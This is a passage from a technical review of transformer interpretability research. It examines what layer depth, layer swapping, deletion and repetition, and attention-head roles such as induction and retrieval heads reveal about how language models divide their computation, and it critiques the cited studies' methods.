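These predictions may come from the lens rather than the model itself. The lens is trained to reproduce the model's final output, and when a layer contains little useful information, the best it can predict is common words. When Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with far fewer updates for the most frequent token, that token still dominated the early predictions. This makes a simple bias in the lens's training unlikely, but the same result would occur if early layers merely lacked information.

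They have better evidence for a change of stage halfway through the network, because it doesn't rely on the lens. They gave Pythia a multiple-choice question with answers A to D, and replaced the activity at the answer position with activity from a different task, where the answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. By roughly the middle of the network, the activity at that position determines which set of answers the model will choose from, and the later layers settle on one of them.

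The layer at which a token first became the top prediction also varied with how hard the token was to predict. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this happened at around layer 5 for words like "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When Pythia recalled a fact whose answer had three tokens, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The later tokens probably appeared at earlier layers because they were easier to predict from the preceding ones, as "York" is after "New". Any description of the depth at which a model recalls a fact therefore needs to specify the token.

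### How wide the bands are

Studies from 2026 still find that depth matters, but the ranges they report are wide. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) examined DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They compared pairs of sentences with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings, and pairs of paraphrases. Their similarity score was based on nearest neighbours and was zero for random pairs.

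For sentences with the same grammar, similarity was above 0.7 at every layer when the comparison preserved word order. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, rose to a high level in the central ones, and clearly dropped only at the last. Grammar was therefore present at every layer, including the early ones with little shared meaning. The layers where similarity rises and falls also vary between models. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, similarity between paraphrases rose earlier and then dipped.

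*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) found an even wider band. It tested 13 models for a grammatical distinction between kinds of clause, and the main effect was statistically significant at a median of 94 percent of layers. The narrowest band in any model covered 63 percent of layers. With bands this wide, reporting how the size of the effect changes with depth is more useful than listing the layers where it is significant.

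*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) gives some support to the older view that networks represent grammar in early layers and meaning in later ones. It describes a transition midway through BERT, GPT-2 and newer models. In early layers, grammatical words such as "of" are strongly associated with a particular geometric pattern, and this association weakens with depth. The method analyses the geometry of the activity without training a probe, so it avoids some of the objections to the BERT work.

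Claims about particular abilities are less consistent. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) locates abstract reasoning partly in the middle layers, based mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks. According to the literature summary in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), facts are stored in the lower to middle layers, while multi-step reasoning and arithmetic depend on the upper ones. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) contradicts the claim that facts occupy a single band. Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies use different tasks, and because some measure what information can be read from a layer while others measure the effect of an intervention.

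What can be read from a layer's activity can be a poor guide to where an ability is located. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a single direction of activity at layer 1 separated reasoning questions from factual ones, ranking a randomly drawn pair, one of each kind, correctly about 99 percent of the time. Layer 1 has hardly begun to process the question, so it can't have done the reasoning. The two kinds of question came from different datasets, and the differences in vocabulary and formatting are enough to tell them apart. A fair test would use the same format for both.

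### Different abilities in the same layers

The evidence indicates that a layer's depth roughly predicts the kind of processing it does. Early layers represent the words and their immediate context, middle and later layers represent more abstract content, and the last layers prepare the output. Depth is a much worse predictor of which subject or ability a component serves.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence for this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each feed-forward neuron's contribution to the answer by multiplying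 the change in its activity between the two questions by the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over the other.

The most important 0.1 percent of neurons for each task area were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. Only the language neurons were also common in early layers. Within the middle-to-late layers, however, the top neurons largely differed between areas. On average, top neurons overlapped by 12.9 percent between tasks from the same area and by 3.0 percent between tasks from different areas.

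To check that the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and tested the model on a different task. They replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on the alternative version of the question, and measured how much accuracy the model lost. The table gives average losses.

| Area whose neurons were replaced | Loss on other tasks in the same area | Loss on tasks in other areas |
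|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation between areas whose neurons are in mostly the same layers. Shared vocabulary could explain part of the overlap, since social questions mention people and physical ones mention objects. However, GPT-2, which represents such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. Controlling directly for the similarity of the questions did not remove the effect either.

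Depth distance can't separate neurons in the same layer by function. An arithmetic neuron in layer 30 is at distance zero from every other neuron in that layer, including those for social reasoning, and may be ten layers from another arithmetic neuron. Measuring depth more precisely would not help, because all neurons in a layer have the same depth.

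## Layer depth: swapping, skipping and repeating layers

To test whether a trained network needs a particular layer, or needs it in that position, researchers rearrange the network's layers without further training and measure how its output changes. Probing the layer does not provide this information.

### Four operations on layers

Layer $i$ of a transformer adds an update $g_i(x)$ to the residual stream $x$. Suppose layer A adds 0.1 to its input and the next layer, B, multiplies its input by 1.1. Starting from 3, the pair produces 3.41. The table shows what four operations do to this result.

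| Operation | Layers run | Output | Change | Question it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | 3.41 | – | – |
| Interchange | B, A | 3.40 | −0.01 | Does the order matter? |
| Replacement | A, A | 3.20 | −0.21 | Can A substitute for B? |
| Deletion | A | 3.10 | −0.31 | Does the network need B? |
| Repetition | A, B, A, B | 3.86 | +0.45 | Does a second pass help? |

A language model's output is a list of probabilities for the next token, and a common measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p$ stands for the original probabilities and $q$ for those after the operation,

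$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The measure is zero if nothing changes. A value of 0.10 means that the tokens the original model would choose keep, on average, about 90 percent of their former probability. Researchers repeat layers to improve the output rather than preserve it, so they judge repetition by test scores instead.

### Why neighbouring layers nearly commute

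In the example, interchange changed the result far less than the other operations did. The same happens whenever both layers make small updates that depend only weakly on their exact input. Let $J_B$ be the matrix that describes how B's update responds to a slight change in its input. To a first approximation, running A and then B gives

$$x + g_A(x) + g_B(x + g_A(x)) \approx x + g_A + g_B + J_B\,g_A$$

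while B and then A gives $x + g_A + g_B + J_A\,g_B$. Both updates appear in both results, which differ only by

$$J_A\,g_B - J_B\,g_A$$

Each term is the product of two small quantities. Deleting B, by contrast, removes a whole update, and replacing B with A changes the result by about $g_A - g_B$. With updates ten times as large (adding 1 and doubling), swapping the order would change the result by 1 instead of 0.01.

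Two layers A and B can commute for different reasons. If they compute the same function, the two terms cancel. If they do unrelated things and neither reads the directions the other writes to, both terms are zero. So if swapping neighbouring layers does no harm, that isn't evidence that they do related work. Replacing B with a copy of A is a better test, because it is harmless only if their updates are similar or B's update hardly matters.

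*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) estimated the largest factor by which each layer's update can magnify a small change in its input, using two real models with 24 layers each. In GPT-2-Medium, the factor was 17.7 for the first layer, 2.2 for the last and between 0.75 and 1.8 for those in between. In Pythia-410M, it was about 1 in the middle layers and 12.3 at the last. Factors near 1 are not small, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why real layers commute. However, each factor applies to the direction that the layer magnifies most, and a neighbour's update may point in a different direction. The approximation is least reliable when B depends on what A writes, for instance if A identifies which noun a pronoun refers to and B uses the result.

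Swapping two layers that are $k$ apart reverses their order relative to each other and to every layer between them. That is $2k-1$ reversed pairs, or one for neighbours and five for layers three apart. Swapping therefore tends to do more harm the farther apart the layers are, even if their functions have nothing to do with depth.

### Swapping and reordering in language models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) swapped adjacent layers and deleted single layers in models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one, as the approximation suggests. In every model, though, deleting the first layer or swapping it with the second was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was similarly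 harmful in some models, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, the next build features of the text, later ones turn those features into candidate predictions, and the last remove unlikely candidates. The interventions support only part of this scheme, because they distinguish the first and last stages from the middle two but not the middle two from each other.

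The evidence for that division is less direct. From about the midpoint of the network, the token predictions read from the residual stream become more certain, and neurons that promote particular tokens become more common. A probe for a word's meaning in context, such as whether "bank" refers to a riverbank or a financial institution, also did best in the middle layers, but its accuracy stayed below about 65 percent on a task where guessing gives 50 percent.

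Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged much larger parts of the stack, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They tested each version on five benchmarks and took the median score, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model. From most to least harmful, they did the following to the middle layers:

1. replaced all of them with copies of the centre layer
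2. deleted them
3. ran them in parallel on the same input and averaged their outputs
4. ran them in reverse order
5. ran them in random order
6. ran them in parallel, feeding the average back in for three rounds

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did more harm than removing them, so the middle layers are clearly not duplicates of one another. They still contribute when they run in the wrong order. A random order keeps about half of all pairs of layers in their original order, while a reversal keeps none, which fits with random order doing less harm than reversal.

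Sun and colleagues suggest that looping the parallel layers helps because some layers contribute only once others have supplied the right input. A simpler explanation is possible. Averaging $M$ outputs gives

$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i(x)$$

so each update enters at only $1/M$ of its normal strength, and about $M$ rounds would restore it. The best number of rounds was in fact roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers.

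Mathematics was the main exception to this tolerance. When the layers ran in parallel, performance fell gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Sun and colleagues think this is because step-by-step reasoning depends on the order of the layers. The test format may also contribute, because a GSM8K answer is a long text that one arithmetic slip can ruin, while most of the other benchmarks are multiple-choice. But format can't be the whole explanation, because scores on ARC, a multiple-choice science exam, also fell steeply under most rearrangements.

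### When replacement and interchange disagree

Garcia measured replacement and interchange on the same models. The replacement distance between two layers is the larger of two KL divergences, one from copying the first layer's weights into the second layer's place and one from doing the reverse. The interchange distance is the KL divergence after the two layers are swapped.

In GPT-2-Medium, Garcia measured the replacement distance for all 276 pairs of layers, using 100 prompts. It was below 0.10 for 98 pairs, which Garcia counts as nearly interchangeable, and below 0.05 for 18 of those. Adjacent pairs were below 0.10 far more often (22 of 23) than other pairs (76 of 253, or 30 percent). Most pairs within the block of layers 3 to 12 (counting from 0) were below 0.10, but that block has only 45 pairs, so at least 53 of the 98 involve a layer outside it.

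Garcia reports a distance above 2.0 for every pair that includes the first or last layer. This conflicts with the count of 22 adjacent pairs, which would have to include the pair of layers 22 and 23, but changing that one pair would not affect the overall pattern.

This is better evidence that neighbouring layers do similar work than the similarity between their streams is, because it measures how the model behaves with a substitute layer. Part of the effect could still come from scale. The stream grows with depth, so a late layer's large update could overwhelm the smaller stream at an early position even if the two layers had related functions. Rescaling each copied layer's updates to match those of the layer it replaces would test this.

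Having a close substitute did not make a layer safe to delete. Layer 5 belongs to the closest pair, and deleting it raised the model's perplexity by 5.1 percent. Deleting layer 15, which is in none of the ten closest pairs, raised it by 5.4 percent. For each pair, Garcia compared the replacement distance with the smaller of the two perplexity increases from deleting either layer. The rank correlation over all pairs was −0.23. Garcia takes this as evidence that pruning is less harmful in closer pairs, but a negative correlation means that deletion tended to raise perplexity more in those pairs.

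Garcia also tried merging layers 4 and 5, the closest pair, by averaging their weights, and perplexity rose by 677 percent. Garcia attributes this to the two layers computing nearly the same function with very different weights. The arbitrary order of units would be enough to cause this failure, so a fair test would first match the two layers' units and heads.

Garcia used each distance to choose which layers to delete from two larger models, Qwen3-8B (36 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). The table shows how much perplexity rose on Wikipedia text.

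| Model | Layers deleted | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | One random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 10.2% | 48.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 45.4% | 116.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 40.3% | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 85.0% | 84.7% | 142.1% |

For Qwen3-8B the two distances lead to different answers. Among 102 pairs of layers up to three apart, none had a replacement distance below 0.10, while 18 had an interchange distance below it. Layers 25 and 26 could trade places with a KL divergence of 0.056, but replacing one with the other gave 0.334. They seem to do different things that don't depend much on each other's output. This also suggests why interchange is the better guide to deletion here. If neither layer needs the other's output, deleting one loses only its own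 contribution. (For three and five deletions, the table's interchange figures come from choices confined to layers 15 to 21. Spreading the deletions out raised perplexity by 15.3 and 55.1 percent.)

In Llama-3.1-8B the two methods tie, although they choose different layers. For three deletions, interchange selects layers 24 to 26 and replacement selects layers 9 to 11. A random choice of three layers did about as well as either, so the tie at three deletions is weak evidence about the distances themselves. Both methods beat the random choice for one and five deletions.

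Garcia followed Pythia-410M through its published checkpoints and found that replacement distance exceeded interchange distance by an average of 0.035 before training and 0.263 after it. Training therefore makes neighbouring layers harder to substitute for each other than to reorder. In Qwen3-8B, the average ratio of interchange distance to replacement distance was 0.37 for neighbours, 0.79 for layers two apart and 0.96 for layers three apart. The advantage of reordering over replacement thus almost disappears beyond two layers, as one would expect if swapping layers that are further apart reverses the order of more pairs.

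### How later layers depend on earlier ones

To see which layers use another layer's output, one can skip a layer and watch the updates of those after it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems. If $\Delta_l$ is layer $l$'s normal update and $\bar\Delta_l$ is its update after an earlier layer has been skipped, the dependence is

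$$\frac{\|\Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|}$$

They recorded the largest value over all tokens and problems, so that they would not miss a layer that is needed only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half substantially changed many later updates, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet the layers in the second half mattered just as much for the model's current prediction. The second half therefore seems mostly to make separate adjustments to the same output.

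A variant of the experiment skipped the layer only for earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top, so later tokens hardly use what most of the second half computes for earlier ones.

Other measurements changed at about the same depth. Around the middle, updates became much smaller relative to the stream. Through much of the first half they tended to point against the stream, which removes information from it, and in the second half they tended to strengthen what was already there. Predictions read from the stream also began to approach the final ones around the midpoint.

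In another test, Csordás and colleagues measured one layer's direct effect on each later layer by subtracting its update from the later layer's input, without letting the change spread any further. A few pairs of layers showed strong effects, and some of these pairs were far apart. Layers can therefore be functionally linked even when they are distant in depth, because the residual stream carries a layer's output forward until a much later layer uses it.

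They also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers. They measured how much each layer influenced later layers' processing of future tokens, then computed the average layer depth weighted by this influence. The average did not increase with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of steps in multi-step factual questions. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that performance on mathematics is sensitive to layer order, since a model could need its layers in a particular order while using the same ones for every problem.

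However, models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics problems did use more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, which reuses the same weights at several depths. The finding about fixed depth therefore applies to the pretrained models they tested, but not to all transformers.

Csordás and colleagues also compared two models of different depth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. Predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, so the stream halfway through the smaller model best predicted the stream halfway through the larger one. This agrees with nearest-neighbour comparisons, which also find that layers follow a shared order across models. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model spreads the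 same kind of computation over more layers. However, a new feature that accounts for only a small part of the stream's variation would barely affect the prediction error, so the larger model could still be computing things that the smaller one does not.

### Models for tables

Not all transformers tolerate having their layers reordered. Tabular foundation models predict a missing column of a table, such as whether a patient has a disease, from rows in which the value is known. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, tested six of these models and found them considerably more sensitive to swapped layers than language models are, but skipping a middle or late layer did little or no harm to their performance.

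They offer two explanations: layers may be adapted to the exact output of the previous layer, or a swap may be harder to recover from because it disturbs two layers at once. The second is incomplete, because a swap also disturbs two layers in a language model, yet does less harm there than a deletion. The first fits the commutation formula, in which order has a large effect when a layer's update depends strongly on its neighbour's update.

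Balef and colleagues also trained a small model with a single layer that runs up to six times. It performed almost as well as a model with six different layers, while a single layer run once did clearly worse. Depth in this model seems to provide repeated refinement rather than six distinct functions, but the model had learned to work this way during training.

*When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 main layers of a trained model, TabPFN-3, on 272 datasets. Repeating one layer in place of the others, or changing the order, lowered performance on average. Later layers also remained useful, as accuracy on 72 of the datasets rose from 82.2 percent at layer 2 to 85.6 percent at layer 23, even with a separately fitted readout for each layer. Rows close to the boundary between two classes gained the most. Six trained layers are therefore not necessarily copies of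 each other, even if one layer could learn to do the work of all six.

### Repeating a block

If several layers together carry out one operation, repeating the whole block might help where repeating part of it would not. David Noel Ng describes such a case in *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026). Ng repeated seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B without changing any weights, and the resulting model reached first place on a public leaderboard for open models in 2024. In a forum post, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), Ng reports that repeating a single layer did nothing, and that repeating blocks much shorter or longer than seven layers also failed. Ng interprets these results to mean that training creates circuits, groups of consecutive layers that work only as a whole.

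Ng's follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), weakens this interpretation. Ng tested 397 ways of repeating layers in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, using 120 arithmetic questions and 139 questions about people's emotions. The four with the best trade-off between size and performance all repeated one continuous block of middle layers. The table shows their gains. On the same scales, the unmodified model scored roughly 0.88 for arithmetic and 0.74 for emotions in smaller tests.

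| Layers repeated | Added layers | Arithmetic | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 31–33 | 3 | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30–34 | 5 | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26–33 | 8 | +0.028 | +0.101 |

Repeating layer 33 alone produced 94 percent of the gain on emotional questions that came from repeating the eight-layer block. If the gain required the whole block, repeating one layer should have produced almost none of it.

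Alternatively, the middle layers may gradually refine an estimate, so that extra passes bring it closer to the answer. If each pass halved the remaining error, one more would help wherever it was added, and there would be no special block to preserve. The large gain from one layer and the looped tabular model both favour this explanation. Ng found steep losses when a repeated block reached too far towards either end of the network, but these don't distinguish between the two explanations, because both allow for special first and last layers.

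These gains are also less certain than they look. Repeating layer 33 gained 0.095 on the larger question set, but in an earlier sweep with 16 emotional questions, no repetition of a single layer gained more than 0.013. Ng also chose the best of 397 candidates on the same questions that measured their gains, so luck probably inflates the results. Testing the four winners on new questions would show by how much.

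Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) found the benefit in the earliest layers instead of the middle ones. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, they repeated single attention layers in Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and tested the models on ten reasoning and language tasks. Repeating a layer once raised scores by 8.8 percent on average when the layer was in the first tenth of the network. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating late layers tended to lower scores. Brief tests of repeating the first layer in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave average gains of 8.4 and 6.8 percent.

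Model size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference from Ng's results. The studies used different tasks, and Eyal and colleagues describe repeating attention layers, while Ng repeated whole transformer layers. The gains are also relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.544 counts as 8.8 percent. Slight shifts in how a small model chooses between answers could produce such a rise on reasoning tasks where it is close to guessing. It will remain unclear where repetition helps until someone runs both methods on the same models and tasks.

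### Choosing a scale and an operation

Depth is most informative at a coarse scale. The first layer or two and the last few have roles that middle layers can't take over, and within the middle, relative depth is a better guide than the exact layer number. Whether an ability sits a quarter or three quarters of the way through a language model matters more than whether it sits in layer 14 or 15, which usually matters little because neighbouring layers there can often be swapped.

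A test of depth distance should therefore compare bands of several layers and analyse the first and last layers separately. In GPT-2-Medium, 45 of the 276 pairs of layers include the first or last layer, and Garcia puts their replacement distances at 20 or more times the threshold for near-interchangeability. A correlation between depth distance and replacement distance over all pairs could come mostly from those 45, even if there were no correlation among the middle layers.

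The operation depends on the question, and each one needs its own comparison.

| Question | Operation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Do two layers do similar work? | Replace one with the other | Delete the layer instead |
| Does their order matter? | Interchange them | Interchange other pairs the same distance apart |
| Does a later layer use an earlier one's output? | Skip the earlier layer and measure the later one's update | Remove a random update of the same size |
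| Does the network need a layer? | Delete it | Delete random layers from the same band |
| Do several layers work as a unit? | Repeat them as a block | Repeat parts of the block, shifted blocks and scattered layers |

Layer A is a good substitute for layer B only if replacing B with A changes the output much less than deleting B does. If deletion changes the output by 0.04 and replacement changes it by 0.036, A has hardly substituted for B. If deletion changes it by 0.40, the same 0.036 means that A reproduces most of B's effect. All of these operations treat a layer as one piece, so they can't detect differences between the heads or neurons inside it.

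## Attention heads: whether one head is one functional unit

The heads of an attention layer run in parallel, so each could do a different job. Treating a head as a unit also makes structural sense, because softmax works on each head's scores separately. Moving a channel from one head to another therefore generally changes both heads' attention patterns.

Suppose a token can attend to two earlier tokens. Head 1 gives them scores of 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Head 2 gives them scores of 0 and 2, for weights of 0.12 and 0.88. If the channel behind head 1's score of 2 moves to head 2, head 1's scores become 0 and 0 and head 2's become 2 and 2. Each head now attends equally to both tokens, although each token's total score across the two heads is unchanged.

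*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reports the same effect in a numerical check, where exchanging a single channel between two heads changed the layer's output. By the theorem that Tran and colleagues restate, the layer's function determines which channels belong together and, for almost all weights, the number of heads. Theus and colleagues point out an exception, in which one can split a head into two with the same attention pattern, much as one can split a ReLU unit.

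A head can still have more than one function, because its attention pattern changes with the text and its 64 or 128 value channels let it write many different things to the residual stream.

### How a head gets a role

Researchers usually assign a role to a head by scoring its attention pattern, checking what it writes, and then switching it off to see what the model loses. The best-known example is the induction head, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier, the head predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry".

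Take the made-up sequence "fig drum kite owl fig drum kite owl". At the second "fig", an induction head attends to the first "drum", because that token followed "fig" last time. The induction score in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) averages this attention over the second copy, leaving out its last token:

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

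where $N$ is the length of the sequence before it repeats and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Here $N = 4$. If the head gives the right tokens weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at the second "fig", "drum" and "kite", it scores 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.17. Real tests use much longer sequences, which lowers the chance level. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), chance was about 0.011, and the best head in each of eight small models scored between 0.87 and 0.98.

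The second step is needed because attention shows only where a head reads. To see what it writes, one can pass the vector for "drum" through the head's value and output matrices and then through $U$, the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each token:

$$x_{\text{drum}}\,W_V W_O\,U$$

An induction head should raise the score for "drum". A copy-suppression head also attends to an earlier token but lowers that token's score, so attention alone doesn't distinguish the two. The calculation leaves out anything later layers do with the head's output.

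An induction head, the standard example of a head with a role, also depends on another head. It can attend from the second "fig" to "drum" only if the vector at "drum" carries the information that "fig" came before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies that information, so the two heads form one circuit.

The third step is ablation. *Reading Without a Reader* switched off the top induction head and compared the damage to copying with that from switching off each of 24 random heads. Switching off the induction head did significantly more damage in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the feed-forward layer at the same depth did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia-70M, it lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head.

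One random draw may not be enough, even when the random heads come from the same layers as the heads under test. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a set of layer-matched random heads in Pythia 1B whose removal had a surprisingly large effect. Eight more draws showed that the result depended mostly on which heads were drawn. The paper recommends at least five draws when the effect of the random heads is large or has an unexpected sign.

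### Early evidence on specialised heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the 48 heads in the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. They called a head positional if its strongest attention went to the same relative position, such as the previous token, at least 90 percent of the time. They called it syntactic if it found grammatically related words at least 10 percent more accurately than a rule that always picked the most common relative position. For finding a verb's object, the best head was right 78 percent of the time and the rule 41 percent. For finding a noun's adjective, the figures were 74 and 72 percent, so position explained nearly all of that head's success.

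They then pruned heads by giving each one a gate, adding a penalty for open gates, and continuing to train. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 points. The positional and syntactic heads were removed last. These small drops don't show that the removed heads had contributed nothing, because the remaining heads kept training and could learn to compensate.

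Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) tested whether roles overlap in BERT's 144 heads in *The heads hypothesis*. For each role, they divided a head's mean attention to the relevant tokens by its mean attention to all tokens. In a 20-token sentence, mean attention is 0.05, so a head that puts 0.4 of its attention on two relevant tokens averages 0.2 per token and scores 4. They assigned a head a role only if a statistical test over 1,000 inputs showed that its mean score was above 3. Without the test, a few extreme sentences could have given a head a role it rarely performs.

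On average, 9 percent of heads had no role, and 71 percent of syntactic heads were also local, meaning that they attended to nearby tokens. One head in layer 7 had eight roles, while another in the same layer had one. Some of this overlap comes from the definitions, because grammatically related words are often close together, so a head that just attends to nearby words can count as both syntactic and local. Voita and colleagues used a positional baseline, which guards against this.

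### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads, which Wenhao Wu and colleagues identified in 2024, copy a needed token from earlier in a long text. Masking these heads sharply reduces factual accuracy on long texts, while masking other heads does not, according to the summary in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026).

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same heads do this at every step. They hid a fact in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for it. They counted a head as retrieving if it attended most strongly to a token of the hidden fact and the model then generated that token.

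| Model | Heads in total | Retrieving at an average step | Retrieving at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 13.0 (1.3%) | 238 (23%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 9.7 (1.4%) | 149 (22%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,152 | 20.2 (1.8%) | 415 (36%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 6.2 (0.4%) | 172 (11%) |
| Phi-4 mini | 768 | 6.1 (0.8%) | 176 (23%) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses most of the activity. They base this partly on the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads two sets share divided by the number of distinct heads across both. For Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between the heads active at a step and the 20 best retrieval heads overall was 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 with the best 100.

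These numbers are weaker evidence against a fixed list than they seem. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the similarity can't exceed 0.13 even if every active head is on the list. A value of 0.12 therefore means about 95 percent of the active heads were among the best 100. Many heads retrieve occasionally, but about a tenth of them do most of the retrieval in this model.

Masking the heads active at each step did far more harm than masking an equal number from the fixed list or at random. With up to 20 active heads masked per step, accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100 percent to zero. But Lin and colleagues chose these heads using the token the model was about to generate, and a fixed list can't be adapted to each token. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) avoids this advantage by ranking heads in a Qwen and a Gemma model on one set of inputs and removing them on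 another. This still did more harm than removing equally many heads in the same layers.

The share of heads with a role also depends on how designers divide a layer into heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models that differed only in the number and width of their heads. Models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others, so a larger share of their heads were retrieval heads. These models were also better at retrieval.

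### Heads for learning from examples

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Induction heads were long the leading explanation for it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in-context learning depends on a small share of heads with high induction scores. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task itself. To find the function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on correct examples, inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

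In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 percent of induction heads with the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, or about 20 of each in a model with 1,024 heads. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the rest. But function-vector heads also had high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and removed function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially.

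The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they were selected for their effect on answers, while induction heads were selected for their attention to random tokens. The result also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Earlier work defined it as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th token of a text, and by that measure induction heads mattered more in the larger models.

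*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) shows more directly that a high score doesn't make a head necessary. Sabry and Belz added short copying exercises to the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. The exercises increased induction activity but didn't consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer did the most relative harm to models trained without the exercises. The exercises seem to have produced more heads with the right attention pattern, many of them redundant.

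### Heads in vision-language models

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, looked for roles in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder, which places pictures and captions in a common space. An existing method lists the phrases that best describe what each head writes. Ma and colleagues sorted the phrases into concepts and measured how mixed they were with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

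where $p_j$ is the share of a head's phrases that belong to concept $j$. A head whose phrases are all about colour scores 0, and one whose phrases divide equally among four concepts scores 2. They found specialised heads for colour, shape, objects and locations, all in layer 12, and one for texture in layer 11. Other heads were mixed or general. The classification covers what the heads write but doesn't test what the model loses without them.

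### Several jobs in one head, one job in several heads

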